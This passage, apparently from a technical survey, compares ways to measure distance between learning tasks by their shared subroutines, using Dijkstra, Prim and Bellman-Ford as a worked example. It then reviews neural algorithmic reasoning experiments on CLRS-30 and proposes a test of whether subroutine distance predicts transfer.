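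The graph doesn't determine what its nodes should be. Mendez and Eaton point out that any function can be decomposed trivially and that a task usually has several compositional solutions. They also report that researchers have no agreed measure of how good such a solution is.

### Three measures

The simplest way to compare two tasks is to measure the overlap between the sets of subroutines they need. As with circuits, this overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of subroutines in both sets divided by the number in either. Counting cats and counting dogs need three subroutines between them and share one, so their overlap is 1/3. One minus the overlap is a metric on sets of subroutines.

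The second measure is the cost of the parts still missing:

cost(A → B) = total cost of the parts in B that are not in A.

The distance is asymmetric, because B may contain all of A and more. It obeys the triangle inequality, because any part of a third task C that A lacks is either missing from B, and so counted in the distance from B to C, or present in B, and so counted in the distance from A to B. It also works for several source tasks at once. If a learner has the parts of the other three tasks, its distance to counting dogs is zero, although none of those tasks contains both parts that counting dogs needs.

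Kieras and Bovair (1984), in *The Acquisition of Procedures From Text*, tested a measure of this kind on people. Sixty people learned ten procedures for operating a control panel, in one of three orders. The researchers wrote each procedure as a list of rules, roughly one per step. They counted a rule as new if it differed from every rule learned earlier by more than one term. The number of new rules alone accounted for 69% of the variation in training time.

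However, familiar rules still added training time. In the formula that best fitted the data, a new rule added only about 1.6 times as much as a familiar one, perhaps because people still had to read and carry out every step. The researchers had also written the instructions so that each sentence matched one rule, which may have made their decomposition fit better than it would elsewhere.

Which subroutines count as missing depends on everything the learner knows, not just on the source task. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a chapter on training, describes an experiment in which people who spoke both English and German produced a sentence 12 times in one language, getting faster until they levelled off. They then produced it in the other language just as fast. The German words are not part of the English task, but the speakers already knew them.

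The third measure also accounts for how the parts are connected. *Binary Diffing as a Network Alignment Problem via Belief Propagation* (2021) compares programs by their call graphs, whose nodes are functions and whose arrows show which function calls which. Each insertion, deletion or change of a function or call has a weight, and the distance is the lowest total weight of edits that turn one graph into the other.

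For example, Blass and colleagues' two ways of connecting the programs P and Q use the same parts, so their overlap is 1 and no part is missing. But turning one call graph into the other requires deleting the main program's call to Q and inserting a call from P to Q. Call graphs still leave out the order of calls. Johnson's algorithm runs Bellman-Ford before Dijkstra's algorithm, but a faulty version that ran them in the opposite order would have the same call graph.

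This distance is hard to compute for large programs. According to *An Experimental Analysis of Graph-Distance Algorithms for Comparing API Usages* (2021), the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The paper tested eight simpler algorithms on graphs of how programs use code libraries, and the results suggest that they are not reliable for this purpose. *Scalable Program Clone Search Through Spectral Analysis* (2022) reports that the usual approximations take a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of nodes, or about a trillion steps for 10,000 functions. It instead compares the graphs' spectra, which are lists of numbers computed from their connections. Identical graphs have the same spectrum, but so do some different ones, so two different programs can have a distance of zero.

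### The three graph algorithms

The three graph algorithms are small enough to compare by hand. The following numbers come from counting parts in the listings, so they illustrate the measures and are not experimental results.

Suppose Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford each have three parts: a loop, a rule for computing a new key, and an update that keeps the new key if it is smaller and records the parent. All three share the update. Dijkstra also shares its loop with Prim and its key rule with Bellman-Ford, so it has the same overlap with each, two shared parts out of the four distinct parts in the pair.

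If we split the queue loop into building the queue, removing the smallest item and scanning its neighbours, Prim becomes nearer to Dijkstra than Bellman-Ford is. If we instead keep the loop whole and split Dijkstra's key rule into reading the distance, reading the weight and adding them, Bellman-Ford becomes nearer.

| Decomposition | Prim and Dijkstra | Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford | Prim and Bellman-Ford |
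|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, key rule, update | 2/4 | 2/4 | 1/5 |
| Queue loop split into three | 4/6 | 2/6 | 1/7 |
| Key rule split into three | 3/5 | 4/6 | 2/6 |

The algorithms are the same in every row. Splitting a part into pieces makes it count more in the distance, so Dijkstra gets closer to the algorithm that shares more of those pieces.

With the key rule split, Dijkstra contains every part of Prim, but Prim lacks two of Dijkstra's parts, reading the distance and adding. If every part costs 1, going from Dijkstra to Prim costs 0 and going from Prim to Dijkstra costs 2. Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford each lack only the other's loop, so going between them costs 1 in either direction. Someone who wants to learn Dijkstra would therefore do better to start from Bellman-Ford, but someone who already knows Dijkstra is closer to Prim. (A cost of 0 means only that no part is missing. The learner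 still has to leave out the two parts that Prim doesn't use.)

Weighting each missing part by its length makes the distance less sensitive to how we split the algorithms into parts. If we count symbols as in the `relax` example, Bellman-Ford lacks the 37 symbols of Dijkstra's queue loop, whether we treat the loop as one part or three. Prim lacks the 13 symbols of Dijkstra's key rule, or only 5 if reading the weight is a separate part. Prim is therefore the closer starting point for Dijkstra in all three decompositions.

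Call graphs can also give either answer. In the first decomposition, the loop calls the key rule and the update. If changing one function into another counts as a single edit, Dijkstra is one edit away from both Prim and Bellman-Ford. If only insertions and deletions are allowed, each counting as 1, the distance is 4 to Prim and 6 to Bellman-Ford. Replacing the key rule to get Prim also means replacing one call, while replacing the loop to get Bellman-Ford means replacing two.

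### Fixing the parts in advance

The easiest way to deal with the ambiguity is to agree on one reference decomposition, as Kieras and Bovair did for their control panel, so that everyone gets the same numbers. This assumes that the chosen parts suit the purpose, and for the graph algorithms, the choice of decomposition determines the distance. The choice is easier to defend if the resulting distances predict something, such as how much training time a learner will save.

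The psychologists Singley and Anderson wrote 107 rules that could simulate work in three text editors, two that edited text line by line and one that used the full screen. As Taatgen recounts in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013), the overlap between the rules predicted 33% transfer between the line editors and the screen editor, but people showed 62%. Taatgen split the rules into smaller elements that each move or compare a single piece of information. Most of these elements don't refer to any particular editor, so the editors have more in common, and the predictions matched people's transfer better.

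Taatgen already knew how much transfer people had shown, so the better fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The National Academies also say that inferring shared parts from observed transfer is circular, but that specifying the parts in advance is harder than it might appear.

### Choosing the shortest joint description

A second option is to choose the parts by a rule. Mendez and Eaton consider it reasonable to assume the graph with the fewest nodes, so that tasks share as many subroutines as possible. Taken literally, this doesn't work for the graph algorithms. Dividing them into two loops, two key rules and one update takes five nodes, whereas treating each algorithm as a single node takes three. Under this rule, the three algorithms would therefore stay whole and share no subroutines.

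DreamCoder's rule of minimising the total length of library and programs avoids this problem because it counts the length of each part. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) applies the same rule to descriptions of events. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presents Stitch, a much faster tool that looks for the parts that shorten a collection of programs the most. Roughly, these are the parts with the largest product of size and number of places where they fit.

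In one example, Stitch is given the expressions 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 3 + x × (2 + 1). The pattern 3 + α has two fixed symbols and fits in four places, which gives a product of 8. The pattern 3 + α × β has three fixed symbols and fits in three places, which gives 9, so Stitch chooses it.

For the graph algorithms, the queue loop scores 37 × 2 = 74, the update 21 × 3 = 63, and the expression for Dijkstra's key, `key[u] + w(u, v)`, only 11 × 2 = 22. The queue loop, which Dijkstra shares with Prim, is therefore the most valuable part to share. This ranking depends on the language. If the language had a built-in command for the queue loop that took three symbols, the loop would score only 6, less than the key expression, which Dijkstra shares with Bellman-Ford. Building Dijkstra from Bellman-Ford would then take fewer new symbols than building it from Prim, since Bellman-Ford would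 lack only those three.

The result can also depend on which expressions the system treats as equivalent. Stitch compares programs as they are written, so it would not match `key[u] + w(u, v)` in one program with `w(u, v) + key[u]` in another. *babble* (2022) lets users add equations such as a + b = b + a, which would be enough to match these two expressions. According to *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021), DreamCoder also considers equivalent ways of rewriting each program.

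### Averages, ranges and orderings

We could average the overlap over several decompositions instead of choosing one. Across the three rows of the table, Dijkstra's average overlap is 0.59 with Prim and 0.50 with Bellman-Ford. Averaging this way assumes that the rows deserve equal weight and that no reasonable decomposition is missing.

At least one decomposition is missing from the average. In Erickson's version, which keeps vertices in a "bag", Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford use the same loop and differ only in the kind of bag. That loop puts a vertex back whenever its key improves. Prim must not do this once a vertex has joined the tree, so it needs a different loop. If the parts are the loop, bag, key rule and update, Dijkstra shares two of six distinct parts with Prim and three of five with Bellman-Ford. Adding this decomposition to the average gives 0.525 for both pairs, an exact tie.

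Reporting the range requires no weights. Over the four decompositions, Dijkstra's overlap with each of the other two algorithms runs from 1/3 to 2/3, so the range doesn't show which is closer to Dijkstra's. Keeping only the worst case, as Achille and colleagues do when several models of the source task are equally good, would give 1/3 for both.

Ranges also discard useful information. The overlap between Prim and Bellman-Ford runs from 1/7 to 1/3, which touches the range for the other pairs, but in each of the four decompositions they overlap less than any other pair. We could therefore keep only the orderings that hold under all admissible decompositions.

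This ordering holds because, in all four decompositions, Dijkstra has every part that Prim and Bellman-Ford share and no part that both of them lack. If we compare Bellman-Ford with Dijkstra instead of Prim, the number of shared parts can't fall and the total number of parts can't rise, so the overlap can't fall. The same argument applies if we compare Prim with Dijkstra instead of Bellman-Ford. In any other decomposition that meets these two conditions, Prim and Bellman-Ford will also be no closer to each other than either is to Dijkstra.

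We can also still say that a learner with all the parts of Prim's algorithm and Bellman-Ford is missing none of the parts of Dijkstra's, but we can no longer say that Dijkstra's is closer to one of them than to the other.

This method doesn't give a single number, and people still have to agree on which decompositions to allow. If they allow each algorithm to count as one indivisible part, all the overlaps are zero, and knowing Prim and Bellman-Ford no longer means knowing the parts of Dijkstra. But this is the only one of these methods that gives a definite result for the example without requiring us to pick a single decomposition, a language or a set of weights.

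### Using the learner's own division

To predict what a particular learner will find easy, we need to consider the parts that learner has, which may not be the ones researchers expect. Chang and colleagues trained a system made of small networks, called modules, and a controller that chose which module to apply next. The system had to solve arithmetic problems written in one of five languages and give the answer in another. After training on expressions with up to five numbers, it correctly solved about 60% of problems with 100 numbers.

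Chang and colleagues expected each module to handle a single pair of languages, but the modules tended to specialise only in the output language. This affects the distance between tasks, because translating from English to Spanish and from French to Spanish can then use the same module, whereas the two tasks would have no module in common if every pair of languages had its own. The researchers had to restrict what the modules could do and increase the difficulty of the problems gradually. They describe finding the parts without such help as a major challenge.

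Language models don't come with separate modules, so researchers have to look for parts in their internal activity. *AlgoTrace* (2025) searches for small operations, such as finding the nearest city when planning a round trip, and tries to trigger them by adding the corresponding pattern of activity. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) propose a Primitive Reuse Index, which would measure how often a learned operation appears in different families of tasks. They contrast this with library learning, which doesn't check whether a part turns up in unrelated tasks. But an operation that occurs in every task, such as comparing two numbers, would have a high index without helping to determine which tasks are closest.

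It is also hard to check that the parts found in a network are the ones it uses. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) calls this a central bottleneck and notes that comparisons of internal activity depend on the inputs chosen and on how the network's weights happen to be arranged. It proposes an exact comparison that needs no data but works only for networks with a special kind of activation function.

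Even a correct list of the parts a learner uses for a task can become outdated. In another experiment that the National Academies describe, people checked sums such as A + 2 = C by moving forward through the alphabet. At first, each extra step took 486 milliseconds, which suggests that they were counting. After 12 sessions of almost 500 sums each, an extra step took only 45 milliseconds. When the researchers then switched to ten new letters, the time per step rose almost to its original level. People had apparently begun to recall the answers to the practised sums, so those sums no longer used the counting that the new ones required.

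## Textbook algorithms as a testbed

Textbook algorithms have known parts, so researchers can predict when learning one algorithm should help a network learn another, then train networks to test the prediction.

A program can also generate any number of examples of any size, with exact answers, so researchers know how a test differs from the training data. It can print its execution trace, the record of its intermediate states. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) makes this case, arguing that the distance between tasks cannot be clearly defined without a clear division into sub-tasks, and that algorithms are a good place to measure reuse because they share so many subroutines.

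### CLRS-30

The benchmark, CLRS-30, is named after the initials of the four people who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Veličković and colleagues considered 94 algorithms and data structures from the book and kept 30, including Prim, Dijkstra, Bellman-Ford and four sorting algorithms. They left out problems without a known fast solution, tasks with numerical answers, and algorithms that need extra memory, such as merge sort. They could keep shortest-path algorithms because the network only has to output each vertex's predecessor, not its distance.

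All 30 algorithms use the same format, in which every input is a graph and a list becomes a graph with one vertex per item. The benchmark also provides traces, called hints. For insertion sort on [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], the trace goes through [2, 5, 4, 3, 1], [2, 4, 5, 3, 1] and [2, 3, 4, 5, 1] to [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The four sorting algorithms give the same answers, so only their traces distinguish them.

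The usual network for these tasks has three parts:

1. **The encoder** turns the input and the algorithm's current state into a list of numbers for each vertex.
2. **The processor** carries out one step. It is usually a graph neural network, in which each vertex receives messages from other vertices, combines them (often by taking the largest values) and updates its own numbers.
3. **The decoder** reads the algorithm's next state from these numbers. The encoder then takes this state as its input for the next step.

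Each algorithm has its own small encoder and decoder, but several algorithms can use the same processor. Ideally, the processor would hold what the algorithms have in common. For Prim and Dijkstra, that would be the loop and the update, while each encoder would hold its own algorithm's rule for computing a key.

In the first experiments, networks were trained on inputs with 16 vertices and tested on inputs with 64. One standard graph network scored above 90% on almost every task at the training size but averaged 45% on the larger inputs, where the best network averaged 51%.

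### Pre-training and joint training

Xhonneux and colleagues asked whether a network trained on the traces of one algorithm can learn a similar one from final answers alone. In one experiment, the source was the widest-path algorithm and the target was the most-reliable-path algorithm. Both use Dijkstra's loop, but the widest-path algorithm computes a new key by taking a maximum, while the most-reliable-path algorithm multiplies, treating each weight as the probability that a link works. In another experiment, the source was Prim's algorithm and the target was Dijkstra's.

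After training on the source algorithm, they tried three kinds of transfer: freezing the processor, fine-tuning it, or keeping a frozen copy and adding a new processor beside it. They compared these with joint training, in which the network learned both algorithms at once and kept receiving the source's traces. They also compared a simple network with a more flexible one that had a more powerful encoder for each algorithm.

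The table shows the share of vertices with the wrong predecessor on graphs with 100 vertices. The networks had trained on graphs with 20.

| Training | Most reliable path, simple | Most reliable path, flexible | Dijkstra, simple | Dijkstra, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Frozen processor | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned processor | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
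| Frozen and new processor | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Joint training | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Transfer helped little with the most reliable path and made performance on Dijkstra worse in every case. Joint training reduced the flexible network's error on the most reliable path from 0.76 to 0.27. Training that network on the target's own traces instead reduced the error to 0.17, so joint training achieved most of the same improvement.

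The result for Dijkstra is less clear. Joint training helped the flexible network, but the simple network did best when it learned Dijkstra alone. But that simple network had probably not learned Dijkstra's algorithm. Its distances had a mean squared error of about 3 × 10¹⁶, although no shortest path in these graphs can be longer than 51. The flexible network's error with joint training was about 3. Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that the simple network had found some other way to choose predecessors.

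They suspect that transfer failed because training starts from the weights for one algorithm, which are not near good weights for a similar one. Fine-tuning can lose old knowledge and freezing can make a network too rigid, but the version with two processors has neither problem and still failed. Joint training doesn't depend on the weights being near each other, because it trains a single set to work for both algorithms. This fits the argument by Achille and colleagues that a short distance between two tasks doesn't guarantee that training can get from one to the other.

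Xhonneux and colleagues also tried to isolate the shared subroutines by training one processor on the traces of Prim, Dijkstra and depth-first search, which explores a graph by following one path as far as it can before turning back. If the processor had kept only what the three algorithms share, it should have been a better starting point for learning to find the most reliable path. But the error was 0.76, the same as without pre-training. The processor may not have learned the shared subroutines. Or, as the researchers mention, it may have learned them, but the new encoder couldn't learn the input format the processor required. That would resemble the routing problem in the networks that learned two separate adders.

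Joint training also helped less with parallel algorithms, which update along all edges at once. When Bellman-Ford was the target and breadth-first search the source, the flexible network's error was 0.10 when trained on the target alone, 0.17 after the best kind of transfer and 0.13 with joint training. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that graph networks already work in parallel, so they have less to learn from a source algorithm. The most reliable path also has a parallel version, which the flexible network learned alone with an error of 0.22. Switching from the sequential version to the parallel one therefore helped at least as much as joint training did.

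The algorithms in each of these pairs were similar. Without a comparison with an unrelated source, such as a sorting algorithm, we can't tell whether the benefit came from shared subroutines or from having any traces at all.

### Subroutines trained separately

Yan and colleagues avoided the problem of finding the parts by training each one separately. Their transformer had failed to sort lists much longer than those in its training data, partly because its attention became too spread out on long lists. They therefore added a mask that marks the numbers to consider. The network outputs the smallest of these numbers and its position, and a small learned component then removes that position from the mask. After training on lists of up to eight numbers, this network sorted lists of 100 without error.

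They then built Dijkstra's algorithm from trained modules. The module that finds the smallest number in a list also chose the next vertex and compared old keys with new ones. A second module added numbers. Without retraining, the combination computed distances with at least 99.98% accuracy at every graph size tested, up to 100 vertices. Prim's algorithm, built in the same way, was always correct.

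This requires very reliable modules. On a connected graph with 100 vertices, Dijkstra's algorithm needs 100 removals from the queue and at least 99 additions and 99 comparisons. If each operation were right 99.9% of the time, about a quarter of the runs would contain a mistake.

This is clear evidence that learned subroutines can be reused. The same two modules should also be enough for Bellman-Ford, which needs only addition and comparison. But the researchers chose the parts and connected them, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would discover them. Veličković and colleagues note that it is hard to decide how to reuse the modules if a new task doesn't split easily into sub-tasks.

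### One processor for thirty algorithms

Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, trained one processor on all 30 algorithms in CLRS-30. They first improved the networks that learn one algorithm each, raising the average score on large inputs from 51% to 74%. One change let the processor combine information about three vertices at a time, which suits algorithms that compare a direct route with one through a third vertex. The shared processor then matched the improved single-algorithm networks on average and did better on several tasks.

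A single processor that handles 30 algorithms as well as 30 separate processors do may be reusing subroutines, or it may have enough capacity to handle each algorithm separately. Many of the algorithms have little in common, so good average performance in joint training isn't by itself evidence of shared subroutines.

The results also depended on training details unrelated to subroutines. A mechanism for leaving some vertices unchanged helped the specialists but harmed the shared network. Cutting the traces into pieces of 16 steps greatly improved the shared network's average performance but made the network worse at Bellman-Ford. Measured transfer between the same two algorithms may therefore change with the training method.

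Newer networks do much better on larger inputs. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) describes a 2025 method that achieves perfect results outside the training distribution on several graph algorithms. The method represents each vertex's state as one of a few fixed options and handles numbers separately. *FloydNet* (2026) trains a separate model for each CLRS-30 task and extends the tests to 256 vertices. This progress makes transfer harder to measure, because a network that already scores 100% when trained on one algorithm can't score higher by also learning a second. Researchers then have to make the target algorithm harder to learn, for instance by providing fewer examples or no traces.

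### Which algorithms should share layers?

In *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the measured effects of joint training to determine how much of the network two algorithms share. The network is a tree in which all the algorithms can use the same first layer, and later layers split into branches for smaller groups.

The grouping method uses many random sets of three algorithms. The affinity between two algorithms depends on how well a network trained on a set does on one of them, averaged over the sets that contain both. Training a network on every set would take too long, so the method estimates the results from gradients, with an error below 5%.

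For 12 graph algorithms from CLRS-30, the tree grouped Prim with Dijkstra. It grouped Bellman-Ford with breadth-first search, to which Bellman-Ford reduces when all weights are equal. Across the training graphs, the traces of Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search had 75% of their labels in common, while depth-first search shared only 30% with either.

The tree seems to settle whether Dijkstra is closer to Prim or to Bellman-Ford, at least for this network, but it might look different if the network had to predict different traces, or none. No weight in this dataset is negative, so Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford have the same final answers apart from ties. The network could separate them only because it also had to predict their traces.

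The table compares scores on graphs with 64 vertices for the stronger of two network designs.

| Algorithm | Separate networks | One shared network | Branching network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prim | 93.0% | 71.9% | 92.8% |
| Dijkstra | 91.9% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 89.9% | 90.3% | 96.7% |
| Depth-first search | 65.6% | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 86.0% | 83.6% | 87.3% |

The score on Prim's algorithm fell 21 points when it shared everything with 11 other algorithms, and the branching network recovered almost all of that loss. The score on depth-first search fell even with branches. With the simpler design, separate networks were best on average, at 75.2% against 74.6% for the branching network. Branches therefore reduce the harm from joint training, but there is weaker evidence that the algorithms help one another.

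The gains also don't match a simple count of missing parts. When Dijkstra and Prim shared a branch, Dijkstra gained 7 points over a separate network and Prim gained nothing. The count would suggest a larger gain for Prim, because in one of the decompositions above, Dijkstra contains every part of Prim but not the reverse. Bellman-Ford also gained 7 points in a different branch, so it is unclear how much of Dijkstra's gain came from Prim.

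*Open-Book Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) instead uses a network's attention weights to identify which other task matters most for each task, then trains the two together. This worked better than training on one task alone, and usually better than training on all of them. However, the experiment included only tasks that joint training with all the others had already improved or barely harmed.

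Shared parts may not be enough for joint training to help. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) trained networks on nested arithmetic expressions and measured the smallest network that could learn each operation. Networks with 2 to 7 times fewer parameters could learn a hard operation, such as addition with wrap-around, when it was combined with easy ones, such as finding a maximum. Combining that addition with a very similar version that alternates plus and minus signs brought no benefit. Tasks without shared basic operations didn't help each other either. A distance based only on shared parts would probably place the two kinds of addition close together and wrongly predict a large benefit. A better distance may also need to account for how hard each task is to learn.

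### Parity tasks with known relations

Another option is to invent tasks and choose how they relate to each other. In the LessWrong post *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, Kaarel (2024) proposes four families of such tasks. Every input is a string of bits. Some of the bits specify which task the network should do, and the rest are the data.

| Family | What each task computes | Built-in relation |
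|---|---|---|
| Layered circuits | A chain of small logical circuits, with two options for each layer | Number of layers that differ |
| Tree of circuits | The same, but the options depend on earlier choices | Number of first layers in common |
| Pairs of parities | Whether two groups of bits both contain an odd number of ones | Whether the tasks share a group |
| Single parities | Whether one group of bits contains an odd number of ones | Number of bits in common |

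In the first family, a three-layer task has a code such as 011, which gives the option used in each layer. Tasks 011 and 010 differ in one layer, so their distance is 1, while 011 and 100 differ in all three, so their distance is 3. One can train a network on all the tasks and check whether a measure such as gradient overlap recovers these distances.

These tasks would help catch bad measures, but they don't entirely remove the ambiguity. For example, three of the tasks in the last family compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, of bits 2 and 3, and of bits 1 and 3. Each pair of tasks shares one bit. But the third answer is also the parity of the first two answers, so a network that has learned the first two tasks can compute the third from their answers alone. The number of shared bits doesn't reflect this. Kaarel only says that a network with good results would "plausibly" learn the intended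 decomposition.

### A test of subroutine distance

None of these experiments fixed a distance based on shared subroutines and then checked whether it predicted transfer. A test of this kind could use the 12 graph algorithms that Li and colleagues studied:

1. **Fix the distance.** Before training anything, researchers write all 12 algorithms in one language, list their parts, and compute how much code each algorithm lacks for each of the others.
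2. **Measure transfer.** They train a network on each target with few examples and no traces, first alone and then jointly with each possible source, whose traces it does receive. This gives 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs.
3. **Remove general effects.** They subtract the average effect of each source and each target, as in the baseline for measured transfer.
4. **Compare predictions.** They check how well the distance predicts what remains, and do the same for rival distances. Rivals could include the share of trace labels in common, the similarity of gradients and the difference between final answers.
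5. **Vary the decomposition.** They repeat the comparison with other ways of dividing the algorithms, all listed in advance.

Each algorithm appears in 22 of the 132 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. To test whether a correlation could be due to chance, researchers could shuffle the algorithms' names in the distance table thousands of times and count how often a shuffled table predicts transfer as well as the original.

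The experiments need a modest amount of computing time. Li and colleagues' simpler network takes about 0.3 hours to train on one task. If joint training on two tasks takes twice as long, running every experiment five times would take about 400 hours on one graphics processor.

Dijkstra's algorithm is an especially useful target because different distance measures pick different algorithms as its closest source. Prim's algorithm is closest when we count missing symbols, while Bellman-Ford is closest when we compare final answers. Both sources would have to use the same graphs as the target, because otherwise Bellman-Ford would provide Dijkstra's answers for extra graphs. Testing an unrelated source, such as insertion sort, would show how much any set of traces helps.

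If only one decomposition predicts transfer well, that could be luck, because researchers who try enough decompositions will eventually find one that fits. They could check it on the 18 CLRS-30 algorithms that were not in the test. If several decompositions predict transfer about equally well, the choice between them matters less in practice than the examples with Prim and Dijkstra suggest.

The same algorithms could also test compositional generalisation. Networks for CLRS-30 can't run an algorithm they weren't trained on, because each algorithm has its own encoder. A network with a single encoder could receive two instructions, one for the loop and one for the rule that computes a key. Xhonneux and colleagues' dataset already combines two loops, sequential and parallel, with three rules: addition, maximum and multiplication. Researchers could hold out the sequential loop with addition,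 which is Dijkstra's algorithm, and train on the other five combinations.

### Where the textbook's parts may not apply

A network may not divide a task into the same parts as the textbook algorithm. Xhonneux and colleagues' simple network chose most of Dijkstra's predecessors correctly but got the distances badly wrong. Training on traces makes such shortcuts less likely but doesn't rule them out, and Veličković and colleagues note that networks trained this way usually deviate from the algorithm in subtle ways. *FloydNet* found that its model's internal states on one task corresponded to the steps of the textbook algorithm, but warns that this doesn't establish that the model carries out that algorithm. A subroutine distance could therefore describe the textbook algorithms correctly and still fail to predict transfer, because the network uses other parts. Experiments inside the network,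 such as moving a key from a run of Bellman-Ford into a run of Dijkstra, could help to show which parts it uses.

Traces also divide algorithms into steps differently from the textbook. CLRS-30 often leaves out loops that a graph network can replace with a single step, such as a search for the smallest item in a list. That search can then appear as one step, whether the textbook uses a scan or a heap.

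Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković (2023), in *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, show how much the contents of a trace can matter. The textbook's depth-first search is recursive: it calls itself at each new vertex and returns to the previous one when no unvisited neighbours remain. To return, it needs a stack, a memory that gives back the last item stored. But the traces in CLRS-30 list every vertex's predecessor at every step, so a network can find its way back without a stack. The researchers changed the traces to show only the current vertex's predecessor, and gave the network a stack. They also stopped it from carrying other information between steps, since it could have used this to rebuild the list of predecessors. The new network did significantly better than earlier networks on larger graphs.

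Task distances computed from these two kinds of trace could lead to different conclusions about whether depth-first search shares a stack with other recursive algorithms. A good test would therefore vary the traces as well as the decomposition. If a distance that counts the queue predicts transfer only when the traces include the queue, it may reflect what the researchers put in the traces more than what the network would learn on its own.

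It is also unclear how far results from algorithms would apply to other tasks. Veličković and colleagues argue that the algorithms in the textbook span most forms of reasoning, since computer scientists use a fairly small number of them for a vast range of problems. Researchers can also write these tasks as text for language models, as Li and colleagues did with 12 graph algorithms and He and colleagues did with data structures. But these tasks have known parts because people designed them that way. Summarising a report or judging whether a joke is funny has no textbook procedure, and may not break down into a small set of subroutines.
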